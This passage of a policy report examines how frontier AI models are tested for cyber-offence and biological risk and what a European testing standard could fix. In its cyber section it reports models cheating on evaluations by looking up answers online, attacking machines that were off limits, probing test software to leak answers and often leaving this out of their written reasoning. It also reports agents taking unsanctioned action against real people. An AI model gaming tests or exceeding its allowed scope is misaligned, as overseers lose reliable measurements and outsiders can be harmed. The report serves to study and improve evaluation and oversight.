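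Members and companies left five questions open. One was whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations only compare performance on public benchmarks and don't measure risk. But under Article 55, systemic risk is the reason for testing, so it would be hard to write a European standard without addressing the question. The other four were what to prioritise with limited money and staff, how much information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test complete AI systems as well as models.

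The second statement, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), followed a meeting in Seoul and appeared on 23 July. By then, three members had published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their results will inform. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as the questions in CBRN and cyber tests. This would be a problem for a standard, because outside laboratories can't repeat a test without seeing it. The statement lists no paper on risk models.

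It also announced the network's first best-practice document, which discusses definitions, baselines and saturation. The document covers only existing tests that a computer can grade, mostly tests of capabilities. It leaves out tests of propensity, studies of human uplift, adversarial testing, expert assessment and tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The agreed guidance therefore doesn't yet cover some of the most important measurements, including propensity, which is central to loss of control, and uplift, which is central to biological risk.

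The members plan to work on agents next, and they already have some experience testing them. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, in which the institutes tested agents in areas including fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

### Where the science is unsettled

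Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of AI risk management into three types. Some reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, some a conflict with established risk management, and some a failure to apply what people already agree on. Their chapter on risk analysis, which includes model testing, lists eleven problems, and five of these involve a lack of consensus:

- how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve;
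- how to draw better conclusions from tests about real-world effects, especially when several AI systems interact;
- how to give outside evaluators enough access without exposing trade secrets or enabling misuse;
- how to build comprehensive risk models when there is little historical data;
- how to trace outputs back to the model that produced them while protecting privacy and security.

Some of the problems with capability tests are practical. More realistic tests are often slow and expensive, particularly if they need many qualified participants. Outside evaluators may see only a model's inputs and outputs, and studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite suggest that this kind of testing misses risks.

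There is also little agreement on how to turn a score into an estimate of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the "state-of-the-art" risk modelling that the Code requires. It compares two leading proposals. One breaks a scenario into steps and estimates the likelihood and severity of the outcome. The other helps set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects with probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives.

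This work is further along for some risks than for others. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario method that starts from attacks without AI and uses benchmark scores, among other evidence, to estimate how AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. They also note that loss of control lacks relevant historical data. Jackson and colleagues cover only cyber, CBRN and parts of loss of control, so their paper helps little with manipulation. On this criterion, the common ranking seems at least partly right about cyber offence, although the scenario method's estimates of harm have yet to be proved accurate.

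### Why a test method needs less than a pass mark

The comparison with HIV tests suggested that a committee could agree on how to test a model long before it could justify a pass mark. Testing drivers for alcohol involves the same two tasks. To write a standard for breathalysers, experts need to agree on what the devices measure and check that different devices give accurate, consistent readings. To set a drink-driving limit, legislators also need evidence on how alcohol affects crash risk, and they have to decide how much risk to accept. Sweden and France could use the same breathalyser even though the usual French limit is two and a half times the Swedish one.

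A standard for testing AI models similarly needs an agreed definition, internal validity, reproducibility and some evidence of external validity, so that providers don't measure something irrelevant. Evaluators could then report the score next to a human baseline and leave its interpretation to a separate risk assessment. A pass mark requires all six criteria, which means there must also be evidence that harm becomes unacceptable around a particular score, and the threshold must still be useful after the years it takes to write the standard.

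Other industries have limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that caps the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both limits refer directly to accidents or deaths, while AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities as a proxy for harm. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can also specify in advance how their systems might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended ways.

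A mistake in a pass mark could also do more harm than a mistake in a test method, because it could block a harmless model or give legal protection to the provider of a dangerous one. If the test method is flawed, the results may be noisy or incomplete, but the AI Office can still look at the evidence and disagree with the provider's conclusion.

A standard without a pass mark would still have to stop providers from choosing easy tests. It could require them to show that the strongest available models don't already get nearly full marks, and to report how well human experts do on the same tasks. An inspector could check both without deciding how much danger is acceptable. The NAAIMES document already takes roughly this approach for automated tests. It covers how to choose a test, run it and record the results, but not how to interpret them. Leaving out interpretation probably made it easier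 for ten members with different AI policies to agree.

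## Cyber offence: objective scoring, but results that depend on the test set-up

A computer can usually tell whether an attempt at hacking has worked. If the task is to steal a file from a locked system, it can check whether the model has the file, and nobody needs to judge the quality of the model's answer. This is an advantage over most other tests of dangerous abilities. But the testers choose how long the model may work, what software surrounds it and how well the target is defended, and these choices also affect the score.

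### From exam questions to simulated networks

*Question sets* are the least realistic method. Evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions and grade the answers automatically. AISI described this in 2024 as a common way to assess abilities quickly. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that can explain an attack may be unable to carry one out.

In a *capture-the-flag task*, the model gets access to a system with a weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 such tasks, 70 of which AISI uses for comparisons over time. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 suit practitioners with up to ten years, and 8 require more than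 ten years' experience.

*Tasks graded by human time* are often the same exercises, labelled with how long each takes a person. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. Evaluators can then describe a model by the length of task it can complete, which is easier to interpret than a percentage on a private test.

The test closest to a real attack is a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which the model must complete a long chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could have got in.

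### How a time horizon is fitted

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate drops below half, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines it. Evaluators rarely have tasks of exactly that length, so they fit a curve through the results they do have. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

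where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 90 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Human time | Solved | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 72 of 90 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 of 90 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 of 90 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
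| 8 hours | 18 of 90 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each time the task length doubles, the odds halve, which means b is 1. The odds reach 1 to 1 at two hours, so H is two hours, although nobody tried a two-hour task. Real results don't follow the pattern this exactly, so a computer has to search for the values of H and b that fit them best.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A report that "the model can do two-hour tasks" is therefore ambiguous by a factor of four unless it states the success rate. AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in AISI's suite, within a fixed computing budget.

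### What AISI found in 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than the trend. AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

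AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range about industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office network before reaching that equipment.

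By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With samples this small, two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the one on The Last Ones more than a third of the time by chance. Results from these cyber ranges are better evidence that a model can complete an attack than of how reliably it does so.

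AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest result, from 1 December, on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

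AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for testing capability but means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The error makes the result less reliable, but it is unlikely to explain the whole jump from no successes to a perfect record.

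### Joint tests with the United States

A standards committee has more reason to trust a method if two government institutes get similar results with it. AISI and its American counterpart, US AISI, tested models together as early as 2024. When they tested OpenAI's o1 that December, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks (US AISI, 2024).

In July 2026, AISI and the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, the most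 serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

A joint test shows that two institutes can agree on a protocol, but separate tests are better evidence of whether they would reach the same result independently. CAISI and AISI separately tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reached the same conclusion from its own capture-the-flag tasks, but on its cyber ranges GLM-5.2 did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. The institutes therefore agree on roughly where the model ranks, but the type of test still shifts the result by one model generation.

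### How the computing budget changes the score

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model may use on a task. A model that reaches the limit has to stop, even if it was close to a solution. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because most models got stuck long before they reached it.

AISI and the security company Irregular then found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A criminal could easily pay that for one attack, but an evaluator has to pay it for every model, task and repetition.

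*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines when extra tokens stop improving results. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models with results were still improving at 50 million tokens. By contrast, nearly doubling an already large token budget on one software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 percentage points, and on a set of medical questions the models stopped improving within the usual limit. A single token limit for all tests would therefore be either too low for hacking or needlessly expensive for other subjects.

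Time horizons change even more with the token limit. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops a strong model before it can finish the tasks that would show its full ability. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

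The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. Citations of AISI's 4.7-month doubling time should state that it comes from the 2.5-million-token limit.

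AISI keeps the lower limit on purpose. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon, and results from different years would be hard to compare. The lower limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but would be a poor way to meet the Code's requirement to bring out as much of a model's ability as a likely attacker could. A provider would need at least one result at a budget available to a serious attacker.

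Results also depend on the software around the model. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by how well they broke into a test network, and Claude Mythos scored 80 while its closest rival scored 49. According to the headline of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, inexpensive software removed these differences. If so, the ranking partly measures the set-up as well as the model.

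### Cheating

A low token limit makes models look weaker than they are, and cheating can make them look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, though none had been prompted to.

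To count the attempts, AISI had another AI model read the record of every run. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models didn't cheat more often. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model misses some cases. It detected cheating attempts in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs. If all of those attempts had succeeded unnoticed, they could have raised its score by up to 14 percentage points.

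Cheating probably didn't inflate AISI's published results. Its staff read the transcripts of published capability evaluations to check for this, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated without being caught. However, AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model is a poor substitute for reading transcripts, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading only the reasoning that a model writes down as it works isn't enough either, because that reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

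A model that takes a shortcut in a test sometimes shows the ability that matters, because real attackers don't follow rules either. For example, it may break into a machine that the testers had declared off limits. But if the model looks up the answer online, its success doesn't show how it would do against a target with no published answer. Someone has to read the transcript to find out which kind of shortcut the model took.

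### Tests that run out and targets that don't fight back

AISI's suite has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. Even with the lower token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. A curve of success against task length can't show where success starts to fall unless models fail some of the longest tasks, and these models hardly ever did.

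Public tests also stop measuring progress once models reach the maximum score. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which had separated the leading models from Kimi K3 in July. Part of such a score may reflect memory, because the flaws are already public. OpenAI therefore built a new test from recently disclosed flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a fall from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may be harder, so memory needn't explain the whole drop.

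Tests on real products leave more room to measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, tested the model's attacks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". But Irregular's difficulty labels predicted results badly. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so a pass mark based on such labels could rank models in the wrong order. Tests on real products are also hard to repeat, because manufacturers fix the flaws once they learn of them.

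A saturated test can still provide some information. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular has proposed a related measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that worked. It continues to fall after success rates reach 100%, and it helps an evaluator judge who could afford the attack.

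Weak targets are a more serious problem than saturation. AISI warned in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but still no security team to notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and lock it out. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders could matter. In its isolated tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

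Safety measures can also make tests less realistic by imposing limits that real attackers don't face. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took unsanctioned action against real people, and it now limits internet access more tightly, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

### People who attack with a model's help

The model works alone in all these tests. None of them measures uplift, so they cover only part of the risk the Code defines.

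The gap between what a model can do alone and what it can do with human help matters most for models in the middle of the range. Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 of The Last Ones on average. A competent human might need only ten minutes to get it past the obstacle, after which it could finish the attack, or the human might have been faster working alone. The average is consistent with either possibility. Human help makes less difference to the conclusion for a model that takes over a better-protected network by itself in every run, at least for attacks of that kind. A standard based only on autonomous tests would therefore be more likely to understate the danger of a mid-range model than of a very strong one.

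### Calibration and the choice of what to measure

Supporters of an early cyber standard have a good reply to most of these problems. Token limits, extra software and missing defenders affect calibration, meaning how a reading relates to the thing measured, but they don't show that evaluators are measuring the wrong thing. Hills and wind affect marathon times too, although the stopwatch is still measuring the right thing, so athletics officials set rules for courses. World Athletics, for example, won't accept a record if the course drops by more than one metre per kilometre overall. A committee could set conditions for cyber tests in the same way.

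The reply works well for a test method, but it doesn't give a committee enough to set a pass mark. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had crossed this threshold, partly because it had broken out of a hardened browser's protections in expert-led tests. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with that conclusion. Irregular, however, wrote that the same model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". These findings may not contradict one another, because nobody has defined how much protection makes a target hardened. Two competent evaluators could therefore apply OpenAI's threshold and disagree about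 whether a model meets it.

Predicting how much harm will follow from a given score is even harder. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that some sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch caused no cyber catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because released models have safeguards and defenders had time to fix flaws.

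### What a cyber standard could fix today

Judged by the six criteria for a mature measurement, cyber tests do well on definition, reasonably well on internal validity, and badly on the link to harm and on lasting thresholds. A committee could still write a useful clause for each of these.

| Criterion | Cyber tests in December 2026 | Clause a standard could contain now |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Clear for a single task, unclear for words such as "hardened" | State a success condition that a machine can check, before testing starts |
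| Internal validity | Good when staff read transcripts | Review transcripts, report attempted cheating, and include tasks too new to be in the training data |
| Reproducibility | Feasible, but with few independent repeats | Record the exact model version, tools, attempts, token limit and any feedback the model received |
| Human reference point | Experts timed over a third of AISI's tasks, but few of the longest | Separate measured times from estimates and say how many people were timed |
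| Link from score to harm | Weak, mainly because targets lack defenders | List the defences missing from the test and test some defended targets |
| Lasting threshold | Poor, since new tests can fall on first use | Replace a test once leading models nearly always pass it |

The most valuable clause would probably be about computing budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, disclose their other choices, and compare generations of models at matched budgets. An inspector can check all of this without being an expert hacker. The standard could also require providers to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving or the cost exceeds what a serious attacker would spend. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", but there is no agreed figure yet. Until there is, a committee could require providers to report performance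 over a range of budgets and let them choose where to stop, provided they justify the choice in writing.

The standard should also require a new test when a model changes substantially, because a certificate tied to the product's name can quickly go out of date. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but a month later a newer version of the same model finished it in three runs out of ten.

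A committee should not put the names of particular ranges, the scores that count as dangerous or any fixed time horizon in the binding text. Zero Energy took five months to build and did not stop the first Astra model that AISI tested on it, while the first standard under the AI Act took more than three years. Evaluators could keep a list of approved tests in a separate document and update it every few months, but the list would count only as guidance unless the standard could lawfully refer to it.

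## Biological risk: strong tests of knowledge, few trials of real uplift

Evaluators can build a network to test whether a model can break into it, but they can't let anyone make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps. Instead they collect indirect evidence: exam questions, written laboratory plans, and trials in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with or without a model. Models now beat experts on the exam questions by a wide margin, but the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners who used one.

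### Questions, troubleshooting and written protocols

*Question sets* test what a model knows. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the biologists' score.

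Such tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. If a well-prompted model can't answer questions about laboratory work, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because laboratory work also takes skills that no exam measures. AISI gives a similar warning in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. While models still failed these tests, their scores gave developers a good reason to think a release was safe, but current scores no longer do.

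*Troubleshooting tests* are closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The model has to pick out every true statement from a list, and a partly correct answer gets no credit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original VCT study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

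The experts averaged 22.1%, while Anthropic reports 58% for its Claude Mythos 5.1. The model is clearly ahead, but the all-or-nothing marking makes the gap look larger than it is. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right 22% of the time. At 90% per statement, the figure is 59%.

*Protocol tests* require complete written instructions for an experiment. AISI uses AI graders to score these from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. It has also checked selected protocols in a laboratory. When AISI had non-experts write a virology protocol, the odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet. The odds ratio alone doesn't give the practical size of the effect, since it could mean a rise from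 2% to 9% of people or from 20% to 54%. Protocol tests also don't measure whether the people who wrote a protocol could carry it out.

### Uplift trials without a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of digital biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is again an odds ratio. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Models working alone often scored higher than the assisted novices, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have.

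The advantage disappeared on a virology design task for which both groups of novices received the key scientific paper. Access to the paper plausibly explains this, although a missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected the task. If the paper is the reason, uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group receives, and developers don't agree on what that should be. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, while Amazon's researchers have used a present-day search engine.

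Early trials of attack planning found little benefit from AI models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant benefit compared with the internet. It also cites a RAND exercise in which models made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

Anthropic's 2025 trial found more uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares such studies and lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times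 for Claude Sonnet 4, with only descriptive statistics. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The Future of Life Institute listed no trial for the other six developers it assessed, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before.

To test Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

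| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the group had well over 1.8 failures, Anthropic's threshold for notable capability. The Opus 4.6 group also did worse than the group using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours and the others had three, so the difference may be due to the conditions or chance. With groups this small, a trial can detect a large improvement but can't reliably rank similar models.

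Developers have responded to the uncertainty with caution. Suspicion that a model is dangerous is a reasonable basis for adding safeguards, but not for setting a pass mark. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns replacing world-leading specialists in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concludes that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6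 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of beginners working in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with funding from the philanthropic group Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

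Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Participants had to work out their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The assessors didn't know which group had submitted each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that models don't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

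The trial was simply too small for success rates this low. For two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose 6% of the control group and 9% of the assisted group would succeed:

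n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,200

Detecting this difference would take about 2,400 people in total, almost sixteen times as many as the trial had. Yet a model that enabled 50% more people to succeed could matter a great deal.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The control group's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%.

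Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, and the assisted group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but these steps are not independent, because someone who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the later ones. The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

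Intermediate steps matter because small improvements multiply. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent steps completes all three 6.4% of the time. With a 45% chance at each step, that rises to 9.1%, an increase of roughly the same size as in the example above. If evaluators scored every step and pooled the results, about 510 people per group would be enough to detect the improvement, provided that everyone attempted all three steps and success at one was unrelated to success at another. In practice, success at one step is related to success at another, so the real number would be higher, but probably still well below 1,200.

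### Why high scores did not lead to laboratory success

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for their results on the VCT and similar tests. The gap between test scores and trial results therefore exists within one generation of models, and can't be explained just by the trial using older ones.

This is partly because experts write the test questions. A well-phrased question already contains the details that matter, while a beginner may not know which details to mention or when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells, the only task with a clear sign of benefit. For assembling DNA, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and participants with models ordered the correct materials no more often than those without.

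Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the assisted group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in cell culture. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks, but it gives no figures. Motivation may explain that result, since the most motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

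Good instructions also provide little uplift if people can find almost the same thing elsewhere. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated a model's help with chemical attack plans as expert-level in 69% of cases, but the plans didn't meet the study's criteria for uplift over a search engine.

These explanations may not hold for long. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they warn against using their own results as a worst-case estimate. Robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents outperformed the median expert on three digital tasks, including programming a laboratory robot. In three experiments, a real robot running a model's programs assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

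### Harmless stand-ins and secret questions

A trial that stands in for a real attack can overstate or understate the risk. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, join the steps together and avoid attention, so success in the trial would overstate what a beginner could do alone. But participants could work for only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, while an attacker could take a year, so failure in the trial could understate the risk.

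Anthropic has tried testing a model on a defensive task instead of an attack. For Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed protection against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift, although seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without it. Nobody can openly check how well results on a defensive task predict performance on the dangerous one, and more careful testing won't change that.

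AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, so outside laboratories cannot check the scores. An independent organisation could partly solve this by holding the questions and using them to test models from several developers. SecureBio, which developed several of these tests, already does this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's model, tested with its biological content filters switched off, scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. A standard could also require a second accredited laboratory to hold the questions.

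Scores on even a well-known test like the VCT can depend on the version used, so anyone comparing two companies' scores would need to know which version each used. When Anthropic updated its version, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order, though Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that don't need images, and the expert average for that version is 21.1% rather than 22.1%.

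### Saturated tests and specialised models

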